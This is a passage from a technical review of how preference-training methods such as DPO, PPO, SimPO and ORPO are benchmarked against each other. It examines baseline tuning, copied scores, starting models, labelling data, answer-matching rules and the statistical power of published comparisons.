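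The new method's lead also depends on the number of epochs. RainbowPO beats SimPO by 0.1 points after one epoch, a negligible difference, and by 3.3 points after three. In a separate test, RainbowPO scored 46.36% when trained for one epoch with the settings tuned for three, which is lower than SimPO's score. Using the same settings at every training length would therefore have put SimPO ahead after one epoch.

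IPO, KTO, CPO and ORPO appear only in the one-epoch comparison. Any of them might have gained as much as DPO did, so their scores are weak evidence of how they would compare with RainbowPO's 51.66%.

Using a second judge, Llama 3 70B, also changed the order of some baselines. After one epoch, DPO had a higher controlled score than KTO with GPT-4 Turbo as judge (37.95% to 35.61%), but KTO scored higher with Llama (55.94% to 55.46%). The half-point gap with Llama is too small to show that KTO is better, and DPO had the higher raw win rate with both judges. But a paper that reported only Llama's controlled scores could have listed KTO as the stronger baseline.

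### Copied scores and reused models

Training every baseline is expensive, so many authors take scores from an earlier paper. This can be fairer than running the baselines carelessly themselves. *Modulated Intervention Preference Optimization (MIPO)* (Jang, 2024) introduces a DPO variant that adjusts the reference model's influence for each preference pair. Jang reports training DPO and SimPO as baselines, but using the SimPO team's published AlpacaEval 2 score whenever a run scored lower.

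The rule protects a baseline from a bad run and gives it a small advantage, because the higher of two noisy scores is a little too high on average. But it works only if someone has published a score for the same model and data. The table shows Jang's length-controlled win rates in three set-ups.

| Model and training data | DPO | MIPO | Source of the DPO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Mistral, UltraFeedback | 15.1% | 22.0% | Copied |
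| Chat version of Llama 3, UltraFeedback | 25.1% | 34.1% | Jang's own run |
| Chat version of Llama 3, its own responses | 40.3% | 43.6% | Copied |

For Llama 3, MIPO leads DPO by 9 points in the set-up where Jang had to train DPO and by 3.3 points in the one where a published DPO score was available. The data also differ between these set-ups, and DPO may do worse with responses written by other models. However, Meng and colleagues measured 26.0% for this Llama 3 model before any preference training, so it seems that Jang's DPO run did not improve the model, possibly because of poor settings. In the third set-up, SimPO's score of 44.7%, which was also copied from published results, is higher than MIPO's.

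The headline numbers do not always follow the rule. Jang's introduction says MIPO beats DPO on Mistral by 54.24% in relative terms, which implies a DPO score of about 14.3%, presumably from Jang's own run. With the 15.1% in the table, the gain would be 46%.

A copied score is comparable only if both teams generated and judged the responses in the same way. Researchers can avoid this problem by reusing the trained model and running it through their own tests. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) did this in some of their experiments in *Triple Preference Optimization*. Their method, TPO, learns from three ranked responses to each prompt instead of two. For the chat version of Llama 3, they trained TPO themselves and used the best models from the SimPO paper for the existing methods.

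Those models were good at what the SimPO team wanted, mainly chat. Saeidi and colleagues also tested mathematics and academic knowledge, and Mahadik and colleagues found that the best settings for these can differ from the best settings for chat. Researchers can choose their new method's settings with all of their tests in mind, but they can't change the settings used to train a finished baseline model.

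Reusing baselines can also carry one team's tuning mistakes into later papers. The SimPO team trained its DPO models as baselines for its own competing method. If it missed a better setting for DPO, every later paper that borrows a model or its score would be comparing its method with an undertuned DPO. Their wins over DPO would then look like repeated confirmation, although they all depend on a single training run.

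### The dispute over DPO and PPO

The longest-running argument about tuning concerns PPO, which has many settings and is hard to implement. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO beat PPO on TL;DR, with win rates of about 61% and 57% respectively against human-written summaries. For the dialogue test, they tried a public PPO model that others had trained on the Anthropic data, but could not find a prompt or temperature at which it did better than the base model, which had no preference training. Their case for DPO is stronger because they hardly tuned its β and because it also won the film-review experiment. But the dialogue test is weak evidence about PPO as a method, because the public model did not improve on its own base model.

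DPO soon dominated academic benchmarks, while companies such as OpenAI continued to use PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, asked whether academic PPO was just badly tuned. They started with an ordinary version that used 64 responses per update and added three changes, one after another:

- They normalised the advantages, which measure how much better a response did than expected, so that the training signal has a similar scale in every batch.
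- They used much larger batches.
- They let the reference model slowly follow the model in training, so that the KL penalty doesn't tie it to the SFT model for ever.

The table shows results for dialogue, scored by a separate reward model, and for introductory programming problems, where a model had five attempts at each. Iterative DPO repeatedly generates new responses, labels them and trains on them.

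| Method | Dialogue reward | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% |
| DPO | 0.611 | Not tested |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% |
| With normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% |
| With larger batches too | 0.716 | 42.3% |
| With a moving reference model too | 0.718 | 44.4% |

In programming, a paper that used the ordinary PPO as its baseline would have reported that DPO won by 16 points, but the tuned PPO beat DPO by 10. Better tuning explains much less of PPO's lead in dialogue, where even the ordinary PPO was ahead of DPO. When GPT-4 compared dialogue responses, it preferred the tuned PPO in 42% of cases and DPO in 30%, with 28% tied.

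Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why DPO can go wrong. Suppose that there are three possible responses, and the reference model gives the first two a probability of one half each and the third a probability of zero. The only preference pair says that the first is better than the second. If a and b are the trained model's probabilities for these two, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

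DPO's loss reaches its minimum when b, the probability of the second response, is zero, however the model divides the remaining probability. A model that gives the first response 10% and the third 90% therefore minimises the loss, even though nobody preferred the third. PPO's KL penalty would rule this out, because it applies to everything the model writes and becomes infinite if the model gives a response that the reference model never gives. Real language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so the example shows what DPO's loss permits, not how often it happens.

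The tuning in this study favoured PPO. Xu and colleagues tried to improve DPO with data filtering, additional SFT and repeated rounds of new responses, but the main text describes no search over β or the learning rate for DPO that would match the work on PPO. On CodeContest, a collection of harder programming problems, the DPO model solved none and wrote many meaningless snippets, while the SFT model solved 15.2%. The settings behind such a poor result should be checked, as with the unusable DPO baseline in the ORPO paper. The programming tasks also suited PPO, which could use the results of running the code directly as its reward. DPO needed pairs of responses, and when the model had found no correct program for a problem, the researchers used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response.

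Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, removed some of these differences. They trained the same model, the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2, with both DPO and PPO on each of five preference datasets, and they trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs that DPO used. They averaged the results of 11 benchmarks in six categories.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
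| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic data | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, but only by 0.7 points on average. It led by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, while DPO led by 2.5 points in truthfulness. PPO's lead in safety comes entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets, DPO was slightly safer on average.

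PPO also uses a separate reward model, which DPO lacks and which can be improved. When Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one, PPO's score on GSM8K rose from 53% to 58%, though its overall average rose by only 0.6 points. The larger reward model is a legitimate advantage for a company that wants the best model, but it makes the comparison less informative about the two training methods themselves.

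Later work has not settled the dispute. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' experiments, PPO earned far more reward than DPO on one task and about the same on another. In He and colleagues' comparison, DPO beat PPO in dialogue by 84.3% to 80.9%, but PPO's score had a standard deviation of 3 points across three seeds. On AlpacaEval 2, PPO won by 72.8% to 68.7%. The evidence fits the view that PPO is somewhat better than DPO when an expert tunes it, but often worse when it is one of several baselines in someone else's paper.

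### Understated starting scores

The model from which training starts is also a baseline. It needs no tuning, but authors can still measure it incorrectly. The model may give the right answer in a form that the scoring software doesn't recognise. Training then teaches it the expected format, and the score jumps as if the model had become better at the task.

In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning. In most of them, the reported score of the starting model was far below what its developers or independent testers had measured. In several cases, the starting model's correctly measured score was higher than the trained model's. Most of the papers were not about preference learning, but the same mistake is possible wherever a paper reports improvement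 over a starting model.

Starting scores vary in preference learning as well. *RainbowPO* gives the chat version of Llama 3 a length-controlled win rate of 22.92% on AlpacaEval 2, while Meng and colleagues' paper gives it 26.0%. The introduction to *RainbowPO* reports a rise to 51.66% after training, a gain of 28.7 points. With the higher starting score, the gain would be 25.7 points. A lower starting score exaggerates the benefit of training but doesn't affect the ranking of trained methods, because they all start from the same model.

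An accurate starting score also helps readers spot a failed baseline. In *RainbowPO*, ORPO scores 22.91% after one epoch, almost exactly the same as the model before training. Meng and colleagues measured 28.5% for ORPO, 2.5 points above their own starting score. A baseline that ends up where it started is more likely to have had poor settings than one that clearly improved, though ORPO may not do much for a model that has already been through chat training.

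## How the starting model and training data can favour one method

Even when authors tune every baseline carefully, the choices they make before preference training can favour one method. They pick a starting model, decide whether to run SFT on it, collect pairs of responses and choose a person or model to label them. All methods in a table usually share these choices, but the same choice can help one loss and hurt another.

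### Raw and chat-tuned starting models

Preference training can start from a raw model that only continues text, from the same model after SFT, or from a ready-made chat model. *Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO from all three starting points, using Mistral 7B. When training started from the raw model, KTO and CPO scored about the same on MT-Bench as a model with only SFT, while DPO and IPO scored lower. Skipping SFT therefore favours KTO and CPO over DPO and IPO.

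CPO probably does well here because its loss includes the SFT loss, so the model learns to imitate good responses during preference training. DPO only widens the gap between two responses relative to the reference model, which here has never learned to answer requests. KTO has no SFT term either, so its good result must have another explanation. The study also used a fixed β, so poor tuning may explain part of DPO's poor result.

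On the chat version of Mistral, CPO came last on MT-Bench with 7.08, behind DPO and KTO (both 7.51) and IPO (7.60). Saeidi and colleagues write that KTO did best on this test, although IPO has the highest score in their table. The gap between KTO and IPO is small enough to be due to chance.

Meng and colleagues tested the effect of an SFT term more directly by adding one to SimPO and training the chat version of Llama 3. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 53.7% to 41.4%, while the GSM8K score rose from 55.7% to 64.1%. A loss with an SFT term can therefore look strong when training starts from a base model, but weak on chat benchmarks when it starts from a model that already chats well.

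The starting model can also determine whether a method appears to have a drawback. Meng and colleagues used SimPO to train the chat versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 at the same learning rate, each on its own responses. On another version of the GSM8K test, Llama 3's score dropped from 78.5% to 57.4%, while Gemma 2's stayed at 87.4%. A paper that used only Gemma 2 would have reported a large gain in chat and no loss in mathematics.

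### ORPO with a separate SFT stage

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, asked how different the methods are when all of them go through the same stages. Their study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, compares DPO, IPO, SimPO, ORPO and four less common losses: APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT. Two of these, ORPO and ASFT, normally combine SFT and preference training in one stage. ORPO's loss is

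$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\big(\log \text{odds}(y_w) - \log \text{odds}(y_l)\big), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{p(y)}{1-p(y)}$$

Here p(y) is the model's probability for a response, averaged over its tokens. The first term is the SFT loss, and the second, with weight λ, raises the odds of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspected that the first term was redundant, because the second also rewards a higher probability for the preferred response. They moved SFT into a separate stage and kept only the second term for preference training.

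To test this, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback in both stages, so that the SFT stage added no new data. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model and loss | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|
| Raw model, original loss | 14.8% | 14.5% |
| SFT model, original loss | 13.4% | 11.4% |
| SFT model, loss without the SFT term | 24.1% | 16.4% |

DPO scored 23.4% from the same SFT model, which is 8.6 points above ORPO in its original form and 0.7 points below ORPO with a separate SFT stage. The 0.7-point gap is within the margin of error, and DPO still leads on the raw win rate (20.0% to 17.8%) and on Arena-Hard (17.5% to 15.3%).

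A separate SFT stage did not help when the loss kept its SFT term. However, Meng and colleagues report that ORPO with its usual loss did better starting from an SFT model than from a base model. Their SFT stage used a different dataset, UltraChat, so the additional data may explain the difference in results.

Tuning could also explain some of the rise from 14.8% to 24.1%. The original form of ORPO did best with the highest learning rate, λ and number of epochs in the search, so higher values might have improved it further.

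### Whether an altered method is still the same method

Gorbatovski and colleagues also added DPO's β parameter to ORPO and ASFT by multiplying the log odds by β, so that β = 1 leaves the preference term unchanged. On AlpacaEval 2 with the 8B model, tuning β added 3.46 points for ORPO and 8.27 for ASFT. Trying 24 combinations of β and learning rate instead of four learning rates would add about 0.7 points through chance in which prompts were drawn, so most of the gain is probably real. On TL;DR with a 3B model, tuning β added 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 for ASFT. ASFT's final win rate was 87.2%, so it must have been about 44% with β = 1.

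It is debatable whether the result is still ORPO. Hong and colleagues presented ORPO as a way to merge two stages into one, and Raheja and Pochhi also list "single-stage" as its distinguishing feature. The altered version still compares odds and needs no reference model, but it has two stages and an extra setting to tune. Gorbatovski and colleagues say they made the changes to compare methods consistently, not to propose new ones.

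The changes to ORPO make sense for testing whether comparing odds works as well as comparing probabilities with those of a reference model, but someone who wants to use ORPO as published needs the result for the original version. It is also unclear when to stop improving a baseline. For example, adding length averaging to DPO produces LN-DPO, which Ahrabian and colleagues treat as a separate method.

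### Eight losses after the same SFT stage

For the main comparison, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with SFT on about 208,000 UltraChat dialogues, then with preference training on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They tried at least six values of β for every loss, in most cases with three or four learning rates. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total.

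They also trained the 3B model to summarise Reddit posts from TL;DR, and GPT-4o compared its summaries of 500 posts with reference summaries. GPT-4o preferred the SFT model's summaries 35.6% of the time. After preference training, seven of the eight methods had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6%, and ASFT's was 87.2%. With 500 posts, a win rate near 92% has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, so the differences among the seven are too small to rank them. Rafailov and colleagues' DPO model won about 61% of the time on a similar test in 2023 with a different judge, so the task may have become too easy.

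The differences were larger on the chat benchmarks with the 8B model. The table groups the losses into pairwise and pointwise losses. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. A pointwise loss has one term that raises the preferred response's score and another that lowers the rejected response's score, whatever the difference between them.

| Loss | Type | AlpacaEval 2, best setting | AlpacaEval 2, average of best three settings | Arena-Hard |
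|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO (altered) | Pairwise | 28.25% | 25.67% | 20.9% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 28.18% | 27.07% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 27.65% | 26.99% | 21.5% |
| DPO | Pairwise | 26.82% | 26.16% | 19.0% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 23.21% | 22.51% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 23.19% | 22.75% | 15.2% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 23.15% | 22.52% | 17.3% |
| ASFT (altered) | Pointwise | 20.82% | 20.26% | 13.5% |

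Every pairwise loss beats every pointwise loss in all three columns. The order within the pairwise group is much less certain. ORPO comes first on AlpacaEval 2 at its best setting, but last of the four on the average of the best three settings.

Gorbatovski and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether the gap between pairwise and pointwise losses could be due to chance. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight methods "pairwise" and the other four "pointwise". The p-value is the share of these labellings in which the "pairwise" group leads by at least as much as the pairwise losses actually did. Only the true labelling met this condition, so p = 1/70, or about 0.014. The result was the same for the raw win rate, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench.

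This is the smallest p-value the test can give, and it would have been the same if each pairwise loss had led by only a tenth of a point. The group averages show the size of the effect, differing by 5.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.9 on Arena-Hard. The four p-values also come from the same eight trained models, so they are not independent.

Unequal hyperparameter searches don't seem to explain the gap. Gorbatovski and colleagues did only seven runs for SimPO with the 8B model, because they used a recommended learning rate and margin, while their grid for NCA had 36 combinations. The range of learning rates is a bigger concern, because the best rate was the lowest one tried for APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO, and the highest one tried for DPO and IPO. Trying more rates at both ends could have widened or narrowed the gap.

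The amount of SFT data also affected the ranking. About 10% of UltraChat was enough for each method to reach at least 95% of its score with the full dataset. With only 3%, ASFT beat ORPO and SimPO, although it came last with all the data.

On other models the advantage of pairwise losses varied:

- With Llama 3.2 3B, the averages on AlpacaEval 2 differed by only 0.5 points (p = 0.057), and MT-Bench showed practically no difference.
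- With Mistral 7B, every pairwise loss again beat every pointwise one on both chat benchmarks, but sometimes only just. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO scored 23.05% and Cal-DPO 22.48%.
- With Qwen 2.5 7B, trained and tested on mathematics, the two types did about equally well.
- With Qwen 2.5 14B, the pairwise losses averaged 31.5% to 32.8% over six mathematics tests and the pointwise ones 30.8% to 31.0%. On GSM8K alone, however, the pointwise Cal-DPO came first.

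The best evidence that the type of loss matters comes from a smaller experiment. Gorbatovski and colleagues used the scoring method from AlphaPO, a SimPO variant, in both a pairwise and a pointwise loss. With the 14B model, the pairwise version scored 31.6% on mathematics and the pointwise version scored 29.2%. With the 7B model, the scores were 29.5% and 29.2%.

### The capacity explanation

Gorbatovski and colleagues think that pointwise losses use some of a model's capacity to adjust the general level of the scores for each prompt, which doesn't affect the ranking. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding the same amount to both leaves it unchanged. That addition does change a pointwise loss, so the model is also trained to get the general level right.

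Suppose the preferred response has a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 1. With β = 1, a pairwise loss like DPO's pushes each score away from the other with a strength of 1 − σ(2) ≈ 0.12. ASFT's loss pushes the preferred score up with a strength of 1 − σ(3) ≈ 0.05 and the rejected score down with a strength of σ(1) ≈ 0.73. Most of ASFT's training signal from this pair therefore goes into lowering the rejected score, even though it is already below the preferred one.

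On this account, the type of loss shouldn't matter if a task is very easy for the model, because the model has enough capacity both to adjust the general level of the scores and to distinguish the responses. It shouldn't matter on a very hard task either, because the model lacks the capacity to adjust the general level at all. Pairwise losses should do better on tasks of intermediate difficulty. A simulation with tiny neural networks gave this pattern. When the artificial data gave some prompts higher scores for both responses, pairwise losses were clearly better with three hidden units, but not with one or with more than four. Without this bias, the type of loss made no difference at any network size.

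The explanation is plausible but hard to test on real models. Gorbatovski and colleagues have no separate measure of difficulty, so they classify a task as intermediate partly because the gap appeared on it. They leave open whether removing the prompt bias is useful in itself. Their results cover only training on a fixed set of pairs, and they caution that these may not carry over to methods that generate new responses during training.

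### Responses from the model itself or from other models

DPO can learn from pairs of responses written by any model, as *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out, whereas PPO trains on responses that the model has just written. Pairs written by the model in training, or by a recent version of it, are called on-policy. According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), such pairs let a model learn from its own evolving abilities, but producing them throughout training requires frequent labelling by people or a reward model. As a compromise that needs less frequent labelling, Meng and colleagues generated one batch before training the chat versions of their models.

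The source of the responses can decide whether a change to the loss looks like an improvement. Meng and colleagues added SimPO's length averaging to DPO and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Method | Mistral after SFT on UltraChat, other models' responses | Chat version of Mistral, its own responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| DPO with length averaging | 21.0% | 21.7% |
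| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |

Length averaging adds 5.9 points in one set-up and lowers the score by 5.1 in the other. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to response length. The original UltraFeedback pairs have a strong length bias, which averaging counteracts, while the preferred and rejected responses in the chat model's own pairs are about equally long. The two set-ups also use different starting models, so the responses may not explain the whole reversal. But a paper that proposed length-averaged DPO and reported only the first set-up would appear to show a clear improvement.

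PPO and other online methods, which generate responses during training, gain most when they have a good source of rewards. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) compares them with offline methods using a "ground-truth judge", a model whose preferences count as correct by definition. The judge labels the pairs for offline training, and online methods can train directly on its preferences. This favours online methods, because a developer with only human-labelled pairs must first train a reward model, which will make mistakes. The paper notes that online training is not necessarily better in that case.

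### A stronger labelling model

A better reward model can also improve offline methods, because it can be used to choose better training pairs. In their main experiments with the chat version of Llama 3, Meng and colleagues chose the pairs with PairRM, a small ranking model. They later repeated the experiment with a stronger one, ArmoRM. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

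| Method | PairRM labels | ArmoRM labels | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 44.7% | 53.7% | 9.0 |
| DPO | 40.3% | 48.2% | 7.9 |
| IPO | 35.6% | 46.8% | 11.2 |
| KTO | 33.1% | 34.1% | 1.0 |
| ORPO | 28.5% | 38.1% | 9.6 |

With the new ArmoRM labels, DPO scores higher than SimPO did with the old ones. If a team trained a new loss exactly as good as DPO on the ArmoRM pairs but copied the DPO baseline from the older table, the new loss would appear to win by 7.9 points, entirely because of the labels. The same mistake would increase SimPO's lead over DPO from 5.5 points to 13.4.

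The headline result for Gemma 2 is also due in large part to the starting model and the training data. SimPO raised the model's length-controlled win rate from 51.1% to 72.4%, but DPO raised it to 67.8% with the same preference pairs. On Arena-Hard, SimPO scored 59.1% and DPO scored 58.9%.

Better labels don't help all losses equally. KTO leads ORPO by 4.6 points with the PairRM labels but trails it by 4.0 with the ArmoRM labels. Meng and colleagues conclude that good data and a strong starting model reduce the differences between methods. DPO and SimPO do have the same raw win rate (47.5%) with the ArmoRM labels, but the gap between the best and worst length-controlled win rates across all nine methods grew slightly, from 17.8 to 19.8 points. SimPO's β and γ also changed, so the labels may not account for its entire gain.

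*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) shows that the number of responses from which the labelling model chooses, N, also affects what a reward model learns and how efficiently it learns. The paper describes a trade-off between how far apart the responses in a pair are and how well the pairs connect different responses.

Since DPO itself uses no reward model, *Elephant in the Room* (2024) varies data quality for methods like DPO and reward model accuracy for methods that use one.

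### One loss with different datasets

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained models on five public preference datasets, using DPO's loss and the same training settings for each. They tested the models on 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction following. One of the datasets is called ORPO, but they used it with DPO's loss. The table shows results for two models that had already been through SFT. HumanEval is a programming test.

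| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Qwen 2.5 7B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1% | 56.6% | 57.9% |
| TuluDPO | 54.0% | 59.6% | 67.2% |
| ORPO dataset | 52.1% | 58.5% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4% | 58.4% | 61.6% |
| HelpSteer | 50.4% | 57.0% | 59.2% |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2% | 58.1% | 70.7% |

The best and worst datasets are 3.8 points apart on average for Llama and 2.6 for Qwen, and the gap for Llama on HumanEval is 11.5 points. TuluDPO is much larger than the others, so its lead may partly reflect the amount of data. Labels may also explain some of the differences. In four of the datasets, an independent reward model agreed with the marked preference in only 70–80% of pairs.

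Djuhera and colleagues then selected pairs from all five datasets to make a new one, UltraMix. The first version averaged 54.2% with Llama, barely ahead of TuluDPO, and it trailed in coding and instruction following. They added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs, then 3,000 pairs for general instructions, and the average rose to 56.0%. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because they used the same benchmarks to guide the revisions and to measure the result. UltraMix led TuluDPO by 2.1 points on Llama and 2.5 on Qwen, the two models they used to guide the revisions, but by only 1.1 to 1.9 points on six others. Its lead on all eight models still suggests that most of the improvement is real.

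Whether data matters more than the loss depends on which losses are compared. In the SimPO paper, the nine methods' averages over six tests differ by up to 2.0 points with the chat version of Llama 3 and up to 5.9 points with the version that Meng and colleagues put through SFT themselves, so the choice of loss matters about as much there as the choice of dataset does in Djuhera and colleagues' study. The four pairwise losses that Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned on the 8B model differ by at most 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, far less than most methods gained from ArmoRM's labels. In Ivison and colleagues' study, switching datasets changed DPO's average by up to 6.3 points, while switching from DPO to PPO added 0.7 points.

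## What happens when one group retests many methods

The most direct way to check published wins is for one group to train many methods on the same model and data and report all the scores. Several groups have done this, and they mostly find small differences between DPO and its variants. They disagree about KTO, PPO and SimPO, often because they set up their experiments differently.

### One model family at four sizes

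Li did about 240 training runs with one software package, so that the offline methods shared a model, data and code and differed only in their loss. The main comparison covers eight methods and four sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of chat models. All the training problems came from GSM8K; the preference methods learned from pairs of the models' own solutions, and SFT used the dataset's reference solutions. The table shows the share of GSM8K test problems solved by the starting model and by six of the eight methods. SGRPO is a form of GRPO, so it generates new solutions during training.

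| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | Not tested | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| SGRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

SimPO ranks last at the three smaller model sizes and first at 7B. SFT is the best offline method at 1.5B and 3B, but at 7B it hardly improves on the starting model. A paper proposing SimPO could show its method in first place by reporting only the 7B results, and a paper proposing IPO could do the same with only the 0.5B results.

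Li attributes the reversal to model size, but the training technique changed too. Li trained all the parameters of models up to 3B, but used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, at 7B. To check whether this mattered, Li repeated three of the 3B experiments with LoRA. SFT scored 18.0% and DPO 16.0%, close to their scores without LoRA, so the technique seems to matter little at that size. Li lacked the hardware to train the full 7B model, and so could not run the same check at the size where the reversal happened. The 3B scores are also a poor basis for this check, because they mostly measure formatting.

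### Two ways of reading the same answers

The 3B starting model scores 10.7% under strict matching, far below the 1.5B model. Strict matching accepts an answer only in a prescribed format. The 3B model scores 62.9% under flexible matching, which usually takes the last number in the response, whatever the format. The next table uses Li's original 3B runs, so two of the strict scores differ slightly from those above.

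| Method | 3B, strict | 3B, flexible | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.7% | 62.9% | 75.8% | Not reported |
| SFT | 18.0% | 44.3% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 16.5% | 42.9% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | Not tested | Not tested | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | Not tested | Not tested | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 6.9% | 40.6% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

SFT and DPO improve the 3B model under strict matching, but all three methods make it worse by 19 to 22 points under flexible matching. An author could therefore report the same trained model as a success or a serious failure.

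At 7B, SimPO ranks first of five under strict matching but fourth under flexible matching, four points behind DPO. Li reports both scores and attributes SimPO's win under strict matching to its reliable formatting, but still recommends SimPO at this size. Oddly, SimPO scores higher under the stricter rule, which can happen when a model gives the right answer in the right format and then keeps writing, so that the last number in its output is a different one. Most users would probably count such an answer as correct, so flexible matching isn't clearly the better measure.

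The scoring rule also affects the claim about size. With flexible matching, SimPO ranks last at 1.5B and second to last at 7B, which is too small a change to call a reversal. SFT falls from first to last among these five methods under both rules.

### Tests outside the training task

At 1.5B parameters, the gap between the best and worst of five methods is 19.3 points on GSM8K but 0.54 on MATH. SimPO moves from last on GSM8K to second on MATH, while SGRPO drops from first to fourth. But MATH has 5,000 problems and the models solve about 27% of them, so each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points. That is larger than the whole range of MATH scores, so SimPO's second place is almost no evidence that it is better than the methods ranked below it.

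On three general tests of science and common sense, the trained models average between 59.0% and 59.5%, compared with 59.3% before training. Li concludes that the choice of method matters mainly on the task used in training. That fits these experiments, which used only GSM8K problems and fairly short training runs. It doesn't hold for training on general chat preferences, where several methods in the SimPO paper lowered GSM8K scores by 18 points or more.

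Li also ranks a developer's decisions by how much they affect the score, with about 50 points for model size and about one point for the loss. The one-point figure fits the first results for DPO, IPO and KTO, which differed by 1.2 points at 1.5B. After Li corrected the seed bug, the difference was 3.2 points, and at 7B it was 3.6. Including SimPO widens these gaps to 13.6 and 5.6 points. The figure for model size mostly reflects that larger Qwen models are better at mathematics before any training of this kind, and at 3B it also includes the formatting problem.

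### Nineteen variants against DPO

In a separate experiment, Li trained the 1.5B model with DPO and 19 other losses, using five seeds for each. The table gives the highest and lowest GSM8K scores. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the variant and DPO were equally good.

| Loss | Average score | Standard deviation between seeds | Lead over DPO | p-value |
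|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.60 | 4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | 1.80 | 3.85 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.6% | 1.45 | 2.84 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.75 | 2.59 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.27 | | |
| BetaDPO | 45.8% | 4.31 | −4.02 | 0.11 |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

With 19 comparisons, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0026. At that threshold, only SimPO differs significantly from DPO, and it performs worse. Li concludes that no variant significantly beats DPO and that developers can safely keep using DPO.

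How much this conclusion is worth depends on whether the experiment could have detected a better variant. The smallest true difference that a test will detect 80% of the time is

$$\Delta_{\min} = \delta\, s\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Here s is the standard deviation between seeds, n is the number of runs per method, and δ is a factor that depends on the significance threshold and the number of runs. With five runs per method, δ is about 3.2 at the ordinary 5% threshold and 5.4 at the corrected threshold. If both methods vary as much as DPO did (s = 2.27), the smallest detectable difference is 4.6 points without the correction and 7.8 with it.

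Li states that five seeds give 80% power to detect differences of 1.0 point or more. At this level of noise, reaching that power would take about 80 runs per method, even without the correction. With five runs, a variant truly 4.1 points better than DPO would pass the corrected test only about one time in five. The result therefore rules out very large improvements but not the gains of one to five points that papers on new losses typically report.

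ORPO may well be better than DPO here. Its runs varied little, and the uncorrected 95% confidence interval for its lead is 1.3 to 6.9 points. The lead could plausibly come from the SFT loss, which is part of ORPO's loss, since SFT was the best offline method at this model size, with 54.4%. CPO's loss also includes the SFT loss, and CPO finished 1.7 points ahead of DPO. Choosing the best of 19 variants probably exaggerates ORPO's lead, which is a reason to rerun ORPO with new seeds rather than treat the two methods as equal.

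### Identical seeds with different scores

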